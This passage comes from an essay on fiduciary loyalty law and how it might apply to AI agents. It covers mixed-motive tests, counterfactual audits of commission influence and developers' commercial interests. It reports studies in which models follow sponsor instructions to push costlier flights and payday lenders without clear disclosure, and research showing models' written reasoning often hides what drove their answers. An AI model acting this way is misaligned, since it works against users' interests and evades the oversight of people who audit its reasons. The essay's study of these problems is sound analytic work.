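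They also refused to imply a promise in the doctor's contract to act in the patient's "best interests", because the phrase was too uncertain and a doctor bound by it would be liable whenever a treatment went wrong, even if he had not been negligent. These objections concerned a contract term, but they apply equally to a duty of loyalty that requires good results.

Smith (2018) points out in *Prescriptive Fiduciary Duties* that only two judges adopted the prohibitive reading in *Breen*, but the High Court has since endorsed it more firmly. Some Australian judges remain cautious. In a 2026 speech, *Equitable obligations and the point at which they become fiduciary*, Justice Owens of the Federal Court of Australia quotes a majority that found it unnecessary to decide whether other duties are fiduciary.

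The legal scholar Matthew Conaglen gives the clearest rationale for the prohibitive reading. *A Director's Duty to Confess* (Ho and Lee, 2007) summarises his argument. Someone who undertakes to act for another person already has a job to do, and his own interests or competing obligations may tempt him to do it badly. Fiduciary duties remove that temptation. Similarly, a school that bars teachers from marking their own children's exams keeps the marking honest without telling anyone how to mark.

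In *Hopcraft v Close Brothers* (2025), a case about commissions on car loans, the UK Supreme Court said that a fiduciary undertakes single-minded loyalty and that the no-profit and no-conflict rules protect it. Loyalty is therefore presumably more than obeying those two rules.

### Loyalty as a duty to help

Smith objects that the Australian view lets a fiduciary do nothing. He imagines a trustee or director who stays at home and ignores the role he agreed to fill. Smith thinks this person is disloyal, but on the prohibitive reading he may be careless or in breach of contract without being disloyal.

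Section 8.01 of the Restatement of Agency supports Smith, since an agent can't act "for the principal's benefit" merely by avoiding conflicts of interest. Arthur Laby, an American law professor, describes the fiduciary as someone who adopts the principal's ends as his own. A son who adopted his mother's aim of selling her house well would look for buyers without waiting to be told.

Section 172 of the UK Companies Act 2006 imposes a prescriptive duty on directors to act in the way they consider, in good faith, "most likely to promote the success of the company" for its members as a whole. This wording avoids the main objection in *Breen* because directors are not liable under the section merely for a decision that turned out badly. The court asks what they honestly thought would work and does not substitute its own view.

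In July 2026 the UK Supreme Court explained how far that freedom goes. Spring Media had agreed with its shareholders to work towards a sale by the end of 2019, and its board left the sale to the chairman, Francesco Costa. Costa believed that a later sale would bring in much more, so he delayed it. He kept the other directors out of the process and let them think it was following the agreement. The pandemic then destroyed the prospect of a good sale. The trial judge summed up Costa's attitude to the other directors as "they will thank me in the long run". He found that Costa had sincerely believed he was acting for the best, and therefore held that he had not breached section 172.

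In *Saxon Woods Investments Limited and others v Costa* (2026), the Supreme Court unanimously held that Costa had breached his duty of good faith, which covers what a director does as well as what he thinks. Costa could prefer a later sale, but he had to argue for it to the board, and if he lost he could not secretly pursue his own plan. A fiduciary's duty to help therefore does not permit him to deceive the people he works for.

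### The sales director who kept quiet

The 2004 English case *Item Software v Fassihi* separates the two readings of loyalty because the wrongdoer's scheme failed. Item was renegotiating an important contract with a client. Its sales director, Fassihi, urged the company to hold out for better terms while secretly trying to take the contract for himself. *Directorial Disclosure* (Armour and Conaglen, 2005) describes this conduct as two-faced. Neither Fassihi nor Item got the contract.

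Fassihi had plainly breached the no-conflict rule, but he had made no profit. The trial judge found that his advice had not caused the managing director's tough stance, so the breach had cost the company nothing. But the judge also found that the managing director would have been shocked into accepting the client's terms if he had learned what Fassihi was doing. The company had therefore lost the contract because Fassihi kept quiet.

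On the prohibitive reading, Fassihi's silence was not a separate wrong. It only left him without the defence that a fiduciary can gain by disclosing a conflict and obtaining consent. On the prescriptive reading, he had to do what he in good faith considered best for the company, and he could not have thought it best for the company not to know. Lady Justice Arden took this view in the Court of Appeal and held him liable. She derived the result from the general duty of loyalty, without creating a separate duty to confess. In *P & V Industries v Porto* (2006), a judge in Victoria, Australia, rejected her reasoning on the ground that the two prohibitions are the whole of fiduciary duty. In *Saxon Woods*, however, the UK Supreme Court relied on her reasoning.

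Ho and Lee look for a position between the two. They accept that a vague duty to promote someone's interests could make managers timid, but they see this as a practical problem because the idea of loyalty does not exclude positive acts. They would forbid any act or omission that a fiduciary believes will harm the principal. Fassihi would be liable under this rule, but a director who merely fails to try hard would not, since he "may not be very loyal, but is arguably still not disloyal". Unlike the no-conflict rule, this rule also covers someone who harms his company out of spite, with no competing interest of his own.

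Because the rule depends on belief, it would be hard to apply to an AI agent. It could still apply to a provider that knew its agent's silence was costing users money and chose to leave the agent as it was.

### Renewing a phone contract

Suppose a woman asks an AI agent to renew her phone contract, which costs $45 a month for 24 months. The agent can read her email and use her bank account. While working, it notices a $30-a-month plan with the same data allowance, and an email showing that she owes $3,000 on a credit card at 24% interest.

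A developer who implements only the prohibitions might produce an agent that renews at $45 without telling the user she could pay less. The agent has taken no commission and has no conflict, yet she pays $360 more than she needed to over the two years. An agent that never handled the renewal would also break none of the prohibitions, so a developer who counts only violations would judge an idle agent the safest.

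Defenders of the prohibitive reading would reply that they never meant loyalty to be an agent's only duty, and that a careful agent would have mentioned the cheaper plan. This is a good answer for solicitors, who have professional standards and clients paying for a service. It is weaker for an AI agent if its obligation to be useful rests on a contract that the provider drafted. A developer who copies the loyalty rules therefore has to build in the duty of care as well.

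The opposite design gives the agent an objective, such as making the user as well off as possible. That agent would put her card debt ahead of her phone contract, because the debt costs about $60 a month in interest, four times what the cheaper plan would save. It might move her to the most basic plan and pay off the card from her savings. Its arithmetic could be correct, but she may be saving for a deposit on a flat, or disputing the debt. The agent would also have exceeded its authority, and if it did all this without telling her, it would be behaving much as Costa did.

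The objective also has to stand in for interests that the agent cannot observe directly. A standard way to write the problem, which Benthall and Shekman (2023), in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, use, is

V(s) = maxₐ { r(s, a) + β E[V(s′)] }

Here V(s) is the value to the user of her present situation, s, if the agent acts as well as it can. The agent picks the action a that gives the highest total of the immediate benefit, r, and the expected value of the situation that follows, s′. The weight given to later benefits is β, which is between 0 and 1. A developer needs both r and β to use the formula, and neither is easy to find.

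The agent might try to infer r from the user's behaviour. She has renewed the $45 plan three times, perhaps because it includes calls to her mother abroad, which are worth $25 a month to her, or perhaps because she has never compared plans. Switching to the cheaper plan would leave her $10 a month worse off in the first case and $15 a month better off in the second. Benthall and Shekman explain that many different reward functions can fit the same behaviour, and that researchers have shown that the true one cannot in general be identified when the person behaves irrationally. People often want a fiduciary because they are bad at looking after some part of their affairs, so their past choices are least reliable as evidence of what they want in the areas where they most need help.

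The choice of β can matter just as much, because whoever sets it can decide which plan is in her best interests. Suppose the phone company offers her $200 now to stay on the $45 plan, when switching would save her $15 a month for 24 months. If β is 0.99 a month, those savings are worth about $321 today and she should switch. If β is 0.9, which would describe someone very impatient or very short of cash, they are worth about $138 and she should take the $200.

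Section 172 handles this kind of uncertainty by accepting the director's honest judgment. For software, a court would probably have to ask whether the agent's estimate was reasonable, which is close to the question it asks about care. In *Breen*, Gaudron and McHugh endorsed the remark that a doctor's duty to act in a patient's best interests is hard to distinguish from reasonable care. The two readings of loyalty may therefore differ less for AI agents than for directors.

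### A general duty with specific rules

Benthall and Shekman made an early attempt to combine the two readings. They draw on Woodrow Hartzog and Neil Richards, privacy scholars who have argued that companies handling personal data should owe a duty of loyalty. In this approach, a fiduciary has a general duty to serve the principal's best interests and narrower "subsidiary" duties that depend on the field. Lawyers, for example, must safeguard their clients' confidences. For AI assistants, Benthall and Shekman list suggestions from earlier work, including avoiding conflicts of interest, making the system's objectives transparent and asking the user for adequate input. Developers can build the specific rules into the system beforehand, and courts can later use the general duty to judge conduct the rules don't cover.

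Their procedure for designing or auditing such a system has six steps. Applied to the phone contract, they would go roughly as follows.

1. **Context.** The designer settles what the agent is a fiduciary for. Here it is a phone contract, so the card debt is normally outside its concern.
2. **Identification.** The designer names the principals. The user is one, and the phone company is not.
3. **Assessment.** The designer estimates the user's interests as a phone customer, from data about her or from what a reasonable customer would want.
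4. **Aggregation.** If a family shares the plan, the designer decides how to weigh its members' interests without favouritism.
5. **Loyalty.** The designer checks that the agent serves those interests and follows the specific rules for its field.
6. **Care.** The designer asks how cautious the agent should be, and whether the assumptions built into its model suit the task.

This improves on either simple design. The agent would fail the loyalty step if it kept quiet about the cheaper plan, and the context step would stop it from reorganising her finances. Richards and Hartzog prefer the best-interests model to plain obedience because users of complex systems cannot give complete instructions. Benthall and Shekman give the example of an email provider that briefly keeps deleted messages in case the user deleted them by mistake, which helps her without taking any decision away from her.

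The result depends heavily on the context step, though, and contexts overlap. If the card payments will leave the user unable to afford a 24-month phone contract, the debt is relevant to that contract after all. Benthall and Shekman say the procedure may be necessary for compliance but is never sufficient, since the law is unsettled and courts will judge what actually happened. They also advise against letting a system keep learning a user's interests while it serves her, because it could manipulate the evidence it learns from.

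Later proposals divide on the same question. Ayres and Balkin's 2024 scheme bases the duty to be useful on care rather than loyalty, roughly as the Australian judges did. Courts could instead read the AI AGENT Act's unwaivable duties as requiring help, and a user who wanted her contract renewed without advice might then be unable to refuse the advice.

*Fassihi* and *Saxon Woods* suggest a modest version of the prescriptive duty that would suit AI agents better. In each case, loyalty required informing the people entitled to decide. An agent following this approach would tell the user about the $30 plan, point out that it lacks international calls, and ask which plan she wanted before signing anything. She would then supply r and β herself. But questions interrupt her, and a user who has delegated two hundred small decisions will not want to be asked about each one, so the agent still needs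 some estimate of what she would care about. The $360 is probably worth a question. The agent should mention the card debt if it threatens the new payments, and otherwise it has a good case for not raising it.

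## Improper purposes and mixed motives

A fiduciary can avoid conflicts of interest, keep the principal informed and still use a power for the wrong reason. Suppose the son with the power of attorney sells his mother's house at full market price, but chooses to sell now because he has quarrelled with his sister, who lives there, and wants her out. He makes no money from the sale, and the document left the timing to him. His mother still has a complaint, because he used the power to force his sister out when she had given it to him to get her a good sale.

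In English law, a fiduciary may use a power only for the purposes for which he received it. A court can set aside what he does for any other purpose, even if the words of the power allow it. Suppose a document gives a son the power to sell his mother's house but not her car. If he sells the car, he exceeds his power, and a court can see that by reading the document. If he sells the house to evict his sister, he abuses his power, and a court cannot recognise that without knowing why he sold it. Lawyers used to call this abuse "fraud on a power", although the fiduciary may be honest.

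### How courts find a purpose

Once a court is satisfied that an act falls within the wording of a fiduciary's power, it determines what the power is for and what the fiduciary was trying to achieve, then compares the two.

The leading modern case is *Howard Smith Ltd v Ampol Petroleum Ltd* (1974), decided by the Privy Council, a London court that hears appeals from some Commonwealth countries and British territories. Two shareholders owned 55% of Millers, an Australian company, and opposed a takeover that its directors wanted. The directors issued new shares to the bidder, Howard Smith, which reduced the two shareholders to a minority. This was within the directors' power, because Millers' articles let them issue shares to whomever they thought fit. Their lawyers had advised them that they could properly issue shares only to raise money the company needed, and they testified that this was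 their sole purpose. The trial judge did not believe them. The need for money was urgent but not yet critical, and the company normally borrowed. He concluded that they mainly wanted to dilute the two shareholders' holdings. The Privy Council upheld his decision, although the directors had gained nothing personally.

The judge inferred the directors' actual purpose by comparing their explanation with the company's situation and usual practice. That method is promising for software because software cannot testify.

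In the UK Supreme Court's *Eclairs Group Ltd v JKX Oil & Gas plc* (2015), the directors' good faith was beyond dispute. JKX's board believed that two shareholders, who together held 39%, were secretly cooperating to take control cheaply. The company's articles let the board suspend the votes of any shareholder who gave false answers when asked who was behind its shares. The board had reason to think these two had done so, and it suspended their votes six days before a general meeting at which they were going to block its resolutions. The trial judge found that four of the seven directors who took the decision mainly wanted to pass the resolutions, and sincerely thought this best for the company.

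The Supreme Court inferred the purpose of the power from its terms and the business context. Because the board had to lift the restrictions once it received the information, the court concluded that the power was meant to obtain that information, protect the company in the meantime, and penalise the refusal to provide it. Using the power could influence a vote, but that was not part of its purpose, so the court set the suspensions aside.

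The same approach applies to trusts. In the Privy Council's *Grand View Private Trust Co Ltd and another v Wen-Young Wong* (2022), two brothers who had built a large Taiwanese business had set up a Bermuda trust for their children and later descendants. The trustee could add or exclude "any person" as a beneficiary, and the deed called its discretion "absolute and unfettered". In 2005 the trustee excluded the whole family, added as a beneficiary a second trust that existed to support the business and good causes, and gave that trust all the assets, which were worth about $560 million by the time of the Bermuda appeal. The brothers had approved of the change, and nobody disputed what the trustee was trying to do, so the issue was what the power was for. The Privy Council read the deed as a whole and decided that the power existed to benefit the family, for example by adding a spouse or a stepchild.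 It also held that the brothers' later wishes could not alter a purpose fixed when they made the trust.

### When good and bad reasons mix

People usually have several reasons for what they do. The son might want a good price for his mother and also want his sister out. Judges have used three tests for such cases.

- **Any improper purpose.** The act fails if an improper purpose influenced it at all. The UK Companies Act supports this reading, since it tells directors to use their powers "only" for the proper purposes.
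- **The primary purpose.** The act fails if the main purpose was improper. The Privy Council took this approach in *Howard Smith*.
- **The but-for purpose.** The act fails if the fiduciary would not have done it without the improper purpose, however minor that purpose was.

Suppose the son cares mostly about the price, but he sells in November to evict his sister when he would otherwise have waited for a better market in spring. The sale passes the primary-purpose test and fails the other two. If he cares mostly about evicting her but would have sold in November anyway because his mother needed the money, the sale passes only the but-for test.

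Lord Sumption, who gave the main judgment in *Eclairs*, preferred the but-for test. He thought it artificial to ask directors afterwards which of their reasons they had felt most strongly, since they don't need to rank reasons that point the same way when they make a decision. A director may also welcome a side effect without acting for the sake of it. On his view, directors breach their duty if any improper purpose influences them, but a court should let the decision stand if they would have made it without that purpose.

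Only Lord Hodge joined him on this. The other three justices left the question open because the parties had not fully argued it, though Lord Clarke was inclined to agree. Lord Mance doubted that directors would be any more candid about what they would have done than about what they mainly wanted. He also asked whether it would be enough that the directors would probably have decided the same way, or whether the same decision must have been inevitable.

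The choice of test might have mattered in *Eclairs* itself. The trial judge thought it "virtually inevitable" that a board with only proper purposes in mind would have imposed the same restrictions, but JKX had not argued this and could not raise it late. Lord Sumption added that only purposes the directors actually had could count in their favour.

### Loyalty as acting for the right reasons

Lionel Smith, who criticizes the purely prohibitive reading of loyalty, holds that these cases show what loyalty is. Smith (2024) argues in *The Cough Drops on Loyalty* that someone who gives a fiduciary a power also gives him the authority to decide how to use it. A judge who overturned the fiduciary's decision because she would have chosen differently would be taking that authority for herself. She can still ask whether he used the power for its purpose, which is a question about his state of mind.

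In *Can We Be Obliged to Be Selfless?*, Smith therefore describes loyalty as a requirement built into the power, so that a court can undo a disloyal use of that power. He doubts that loyalty is an ordinary duty, which someone breaches and then compensates for. Undoing the act works better for some of what AI agents do than for the rest, since a provider can refund a purchase but cannot undo having read someone's email.

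### Testing an AI agent for its purpose

The court's first step applies readily to AI agents. Suppose a user lets a travel program read her inbox to find the dates of a conference. If the program also searches her messages for signs of how much she can afford, it stays within the permission but goes outside the purpose for which she gave it. After *Grand View*, a provider that owed her fiduciary duties could not rely simply on her having clicked "full access". Unlike the brothers, the user can change the purpose later by telling the program.

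The second step is harder because the program probably has no state of mind to find. The people who wrote its instructions do have one, and a court can apply the ordinary test to them if their emails show that they told the program to look for signs of wealth so that they could charge more. Often there will be no such email, or nobody will have intended the behaviour. Lord Sumption's version of the question is then the most useful, because an auditor can answer it by re-running the program without a particular influence, as with the hotel bookings.

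Suppose a shopping agent's instructions mention a commission on one brand of headphones. An auditor runs 1,000 requests with those instructions and 1,000 with the commission line deleted. The agent picks the affiliated brand in 62% of the first set and 40% of the second, so the commission adds 22 affiliated picks per 100 requests, with a margin of error of about four. If the commission never leads the agent to reject the brand, it was decisive in 22 of every 62 affiliated picks, or about 35%.

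| Test | What the figures show about the 62 affiliated picks |
|---|---|
| Any improper purpose | All 62 are suspect, since the commission was in the instructions each time and clearly had an effect |
| Primary purpose | Nothing yet; the auditor would have to remove price, reviews and other factors in turn and compare the effects |
| But-for purpose | About 22 picks fail, but the totals do not show which |

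If each buyer has to prove that the commission probably decided her purchase, all 62 will lose, because the chance is only 35% for each of them. Yet the commission did decide 22 of the purchases. If the provider has to prove that the agent would have made the same choice without the commission, the result depends on whether that choice must have been probable or inevitable, a question Lord Mance left unanswered. The 65% chance of the same choice is enough to defeat all 62 buyers if it only had to be probable, but none of them if it had to be inevitable.

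The 35% is also a minimum. Some models might avoid a product once they learn that someone is paying for it. If the commission turned the agent away from the headphones in 10 requests out of 100, it must have turned it towards them in 32 to produce the same totals, and it then decided 32 of the 62 picks, or 52%. In general, if the agent picks the affiliated product at rate p₁ with the commission and a lower rate p₀ without it, the decisive share lies between

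(p₁ − p₀) / p₁ and min(1, (1 − p₀) / p₁),

which here means between 35% and 97%.

The auditor can narrow the range by repeating one buyer's request many times. If the system recommends the affiliated headphones in 95% of runs with the commission and 5% without it, the commission caused at least 90 of every 95 recommendations in the commission runs, and this buyer has a strong case. The auditor must use the buyer's exact wording, because *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that adding about thirty tokens to a user's prompt removed the effect of sponsorship in all twelve models tested, except for harmful products.

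Lord Sumption's point about actual purposes requires another experiment. An agent with the commission in its instructions may pick the affiliated headphones without comparing anything, yet pick the same pair after a careful comparison when the commission is removed. It would pass the first test, although no proper consideration influenced its choice when the commission was present. So the auditor should also leave the commission in and raise the price of the headphones by $100. If the agent picks them as often as before, price probably played little part in its choice.

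### What a model's written reasoning is worth

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning looks like better evidence of purpose than a director's testimony, since the model produces it before anyone has complained. Researchers have tested whether it shows what drove the answer by asking a model the same question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint evidently influenced it, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

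In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that when a hint had evidently changed the answer of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, the model's reasoning mentioned the hint only 39% of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) extended the experiment to twelve open-weight models and six types of hint. It also reviews earlier work, including a study that found unfaithful reasoning to be frequent in natural settings without planted hints. Another study found that models whose reasoning appears faithful can still be hard to monitor because they leave out key factors, and that this varies sharply between families of models.

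Users often see only the final answer, which reveals less than the reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a companion paper, looked at cases in which a model followed a misleading hint. In 55.4% of them, the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. The paper searched for keywords, so it would also count a model that mentioned a hint to dismiss it. Still, a court that ordered a provider to produce the hidden reasoning would often learn something the user could not.

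A model's reasoning may also have little to do with its answer. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that the model's final answer did not always follow from its reasoning. A shopping agent could write a fair comparison of six pairs of headphones and then recommend the pair that pays a commission.

This evidence is therefore more useful to a provider's opponent than to the provider. Reasoning that gives the commission as a ground for the choice is strong evidence of an improper purpose, but the absence of any mention of it proves little. The judge in *Howard Smith* treated the directors' explanation with the same caution. However, the hint experiments used exam-style questions, and models may disclose a commission more or less often than a hint.

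Researchers are also trying to detect the influence from a model's internal activity. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, translate the activity in a model's layers into words at each step of its reasoning, then train a classifier on those descriptions to detect where the written reasoning does not match the computation. They report that the method carries over to other datasets and model types. An auditor would need access to the model's internals, which for most commercial products only the provider has.

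### Whether motive is needed at all

Many lawyers would rather avoid the question of motive. Stephen Smith's *The Deed Not the Motive* (2016), the essay that Lionel Smith was answering, argues that the law should judge fiduciaries only by whether they carried out their task. He regards the no-conflict rule as a precaution that courts can enforce without examining anyone's loyalty. Ayres and Balkin would take the same approach to software, applying objective standards to "risky agents without intentions."

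This reply is largely right about commissions. Under the strict no-conflict rule, the buyer of the headphones could complain about the undisclosed commission without showing that it had any effect, so the 62% and 40% would not matter. But *Howard Smith* and *Eclairs* were disputes about purpose, and in both cases the directors were pursuing something other than money for themselves.

An AI developer could do the same. Suppose its staff care about the climate and train an AI travel agent to favour trains over flights. Nobody pays them for this, and every journey the agent books is reasonable. A court that looked only for conflicts of interest or careless bookings would find nothing wrong. But the user asked for the most convenient way to reach Lyon, and the developer used the choice she had delegated to advance its own cause, which may be a good one, as the JKX directors thought theirs was.

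Objective tests also fail to detect when an agent's apparent loyalty is only luck. In *Intentions, Compliance, and Fiduciary Obligations* (2014), the legal scholars Stephen Galoob and Ethan Leib argue that a person can keep a promise for any reason but cannot be loyal by accident. If the best hotel happens to pay the highest commission, an agent that chooses by commission will book the best hotel every time. Anyone who checks the bookings will find no problem until another hotel offers more. A developer can expose the problem before release by testing the agent with the commission removed from its instructions.

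A loyal provider can still be paid. Galoob and Leib, in *Motives and Fiduciary Loyalty*, reject the idea that a financial motive rules out loyalty, since most commercial fiduciaries work for pay. The auditor is only looking for considerations that should not affect the choice, and she has to know which ones to look for. For example, nobody will test whether the travel agent prefers trains unless someone suspects that it does.

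## The developer's commercial interests

An auditor who reruns an AI agent's choices with one influence removed must first decide which influences to test. For a human fiduciary, she would start with his own finances, then check his family and other businesses. Software has no money or family, but the companies behind it gain or lose from its choices, so the auditor needs a rule for whose gains count.

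### Whose interests count as the fiduciary's own

Trust law needs the same rule, because a trustee who may not buy the trust's house could otherwise have his wife buy it. Section 802(c) of the Uniform Trust Code presumes a conflict when the trustee deals with any of these:

- his spouse
- his descendants, siblings or parents, or their spouses
- his agent or lawyer
- a business in which he, or someone who owns a significant share of him, has an interest that might affect his judgment

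The last item covers the business interests of any trustee, but its words about an owner apply only when the trustee is a company. This presumption is milder than the one the sole-interest rule applies to a trustee who buys for himself. The trustee can rebut this presumption by showing that the relationship did not affect the deal.

ERISA, the 1974 federal statute on private pension and benefit plans, relies more on lists and percentages. It bars most dealings between a plan and its "parties in interest" unless an exemption applies. Parties in interest include the plan's fiduciaries, the employer, firms that serve the plan, and many of their relatives and affiliates. For example, a company is a party in interest if a firm that serves the plan owns at least half of the company.

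Suppose the provider of an AI travel agent owns 30% of a hotel chain. An ERISA-style list would leave out the chain because the stake is below 50%. The Code's wording would cover the stake if it might affect the provider's judgment, which a 30% stake probably would. A developer could load a list of forbidden companies into an agent in an afternoon, but a provider could keep companies off the list by owning only 49% of each.

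If the provider is treated as the trustee, the interests of its parent company, its subsidiaries, its large investors and the businesses that pay it also become relevant. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, proposes assigning the duties according to control, so that whoever sets the training objectives owes loyalty in setting them and whoever monitors users owes care in monitoring them. Some interests are unrelated to sales. For example, Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, suggests that when a user asks Grok about its owner, Elon Musk, Grok could remind the user that it is unlikely to be neutral.

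### What a provider stands to gain

Six commercial interests matter most. They differ in how easily an auditor can remove them and run the same request again.

| Interest | How it can bend the agent's choices | Can an auditor remove it and rerun? |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Favouring companies that buy ads | Yes, if the agent's instructions name the sponsors |
| Commissions | Booking the hotel that pays | Yes, if the agent can see the rates |
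| The provider's own products | Sending shoppers to its own store | Partly, because the model still recognises the brand |
| Engagement | Flattering the user or prolonging the conversation | No, she would need a model trained without that goal |
| Reuse of data | Collecting more than the task needs | No, the booking may be perfect and the misuse comes later |
| Hidden instructions from a deploying business | Keeping quiet about a competitor's price | Yes, if someone hands over the instructions |

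One product can involve several of these interests. In April 2025 Amazon launched Buy for Me, an agent that buys from other shops' websites without the customer leaving Amazon's app. In May 2026 Amazon folded it into Alexa for Shopping, which also draws on the customer's shopping history and audio data. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), point out that Amazon does not tell users how the agent weighs Amazon's own products, profit margins and advertisers against users' interests. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, cite a shopping service called Daydream that takes a 20% commission on the sales it generates.

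Advertising has grown fastest. Google put ads in its AI Overviews on desktop in May 2025, and OpenAI began testing them in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, published on 21 October, puts the total at 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers. Only users of the Free and Go plans see the ads. Geo News' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to Pakistan, 25 other countries* (2026) adds that in September the company began testing business-sponsored agents with selected American advertisers. By then the ads were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries* (2026). Financial services rose from 2% of American ad spending on ChatGPT in April to 13% in September, according to Sensor Tower figures in Digiday's *In graphic detail* (2026).

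OpenAI promises what it calls answer independence, writing in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." Even if the company keeps that promise, the conversation can influence the ads. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, reports that a language model infers what the user wants from several turns of the conversation before an auction fills the ad space. OpenAI says that advertisers do not see the conversations. That protects the user's privacy, but a fiduciary must also answer for his own use of what he learns, as Boardman did for his share purchases.

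### The companies' own rules

Desai and Riedl examine the February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a published document that sets out how the company's models should behave. It ranks instructions in a "chain of command", with the platform's first, then those of the developer who builds a product on the model, and then the user's. In one of its examples, a developer tells the assistant for a shop called Acme to steer customers towards Acme's products. When a customer asks about buying a competitor's product, the approved reply is to decline politely and offer to describe something similar at Acme.

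Users don't expect a company's own assistant to recommend competitors, just as they don't expect it of a shop clerk. A conflict arises if the company offers an agent to shop on the user's behalf but instructs it to favor the company's products. Desai and Riedl conclude that such an agent would legally be working for the company that deployed it.

By late 2025 the Model Spec also barred models from pursuing revenue or sales for OpenAI as a goal of their own. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, similarly says that Anthropic's interests should get no special weight in Claude's advice, apart from legal, financial and reputational harm that Claude's behaviour could cause the company. It lets businesses that build on Claude restrict what it does but not turn it against users' basic interests, and it says Claude should by default tell users what it cannot help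 with so that they can look elsewhere.

Both documents are stricter about the model company's interests than about those of the businesses that build on its models. Within limits, a business can still have the model pursue the business's commercial goals, and neither document applies anything like the no-conflict rule to those goals.

### Twenty-three models and a flight to Mumbai

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested what models do when a business gives them a commercial goal. They told each of 23 models that it was the booking assistant for a travel site with a sponsorship agreement with three airlines. A user wanted to get to Mumbai, and the model saw two flights on comparable schedules, a sponsored one at $1,200 to $1,500 and another at $500 to $700. Wu and colleagues varied whether the user seemed rich or poor and whether the model reasoned before answering.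 They ran 100 trials of each combination, or 400 per model.

According to the marketing company Goodie's summary of the results, 18 of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time, although the instruction to favour the sponsor was only a soft suggestion. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in about 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%.

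In another experiment, the user had already named the cheaper flight and asked to book it. FeedBagel's *Study Finds Most AI Chatbots Prioritize Ad Revenue Over User Welfare* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 brought up the sponsored alternative in 94% of these trials. A model with a middling result on one test can therefore do badly on another. In two further experiments, a general assistant had instructions to promote sponsors. In one, the user wanted help with a maths problem that the model could solve itself, and the sponsors were study tools. In the other, the user described money troubles, and the sponsors were payday lenders.

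*Just Ask for a Table* repeated all four experiments on ten newer open-weight models and two models from the original set, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, with 100 trials per model in each experiment.

| What the model did | Ten open-weight models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended the sponsored flight | 47% | 53% |
| Raised the sponsored flight when the user had chosen the other | 42% | 45% |
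| Failed to disclose the sponsorship clearly when it did so | 72% | 69% |
| Promoted a study tool to a user with a maths problem | 68% | 31% |
| Promoted a payday lender to a user short of money | 96% | 100% |

At the midpoint of each price range, the sponsored flight costs $750 more, so recommending it 47% of the time costs the average user about $350 per request. The experiment did not include a run without the sponsorship cue, so some of that cost might occur without sponsorship. But adding a short request for a neutral comparison table cut the ten models' rate to 1%, so they could evidently identify the better deal.

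The replication also shows how fragile such figures are. In the first attempt, the second model used to judge the replies ran out of room to reason and returned blanks, which made the sponsored rate look like 4.7%. GPT-4o's rate was 45%, against about 71% implied by the original paper, and the most likely explanation is that OpenAI had changed the model in between. A fiduciary audit of an AI agent would therefore need to state when it was done.

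These experiments tested a booking site's own assistant, acting on the site's instructions. They show that a business can get most models to work against the customer with a sentence or two of instruction, which takes far less effort than bribing a workforce. They do not show that ChatGPT or any other consumer product steers its users today, and they could not detect steering that came from training rather than instructions.

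Counting recommendations also misses cases where users choose for themselves after hearing a slanted description. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) compared how chat models described sponsored and unsponsored books. In the persuasion condition, superlatives and emotional language appeared 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books, while caveats and warnings appeared 55 points more often for unsponsored ones. Outright false claims were rare, at 3 points, so an auditor who checked only facts would find few problems.

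Companies could measure some of this themselves, but *TourMart* (2026), which proposes an audit method for AI travel agents, finds no platform that publishes a measure of how its recommendations affect users' welfare. Companies usually rely on A/B tests, which show two groups of users different versions and compare their bookings. These tests count a booking as a success whether the message helped the traveller find the right hotel or talked her into the wrong one.

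### Training loyalty into the agent

*AI Loyalty* (2020), by Anthony Aguirre and three co-authors, was an early paper on loyal AI. They called a system loyal to the degree that it minimises conflicts of interest, makes the remaining ones transparent and puts its users' interests first. They wanted designers to consider loyalty from the start, alongside fairness and privacy, and thought loyal products would have a commercial advantage because people would prefer them.

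Companies commonly train models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Desai and Riedl, a law professor and a computer scientist, propose adding loyalty and disclosure to these trained values. Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a phonograph for under $450, and it buys one for $350 when an identical model was on sale for $300. The agent did the task within budget and hurt nobody in any obvious way, so it passes on helpfulness and harmlessness. But if the more expensive seller pays the agent's company a commission, a human agent who did the same would have breached the duty of loyalty. In an earlier paper, *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025), they call this the agentic loyalty problem. The disclosure they propose includes telling sellers when they are dealing with an AI agent.

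They also expect a legal benefit for companies that move early. eBay spent almost $20 million a year on trust and safety, including work against counterfeits, before any law required it to, and that helped it defeat a lawsuit by the jeweller Tiffany.

Training of this kind would probably help with the Mumbai flights, where the user's interest was plain and the models ignored it. But a model has to know whom it is acting for. The same model may serve Acme one day and Acme's customer the next, and loyalty to each requires opposite conduct. Training also leaves the provider's motive in place, a point Lange makes about any correction to a system's behaviour. The company still earns money from engagement and controls the model, so it faces the same temptation when it next makes decisions about the model.

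### Eliminate, neutralise or cease

Lange therefore applies loyalty to the company's decisions, and above all to its choice of training targets. He borrows three steps from fiduciary law. The company must eliminate a conflict if it can, and otherwise neutralise it so that it does not shape the company's judgment. If it can do neither, it must stop the conflicted activity.

An invented example shows what each step would mean. Suppose a developer trains a model to prefer answers with a high score

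R = U + λE,

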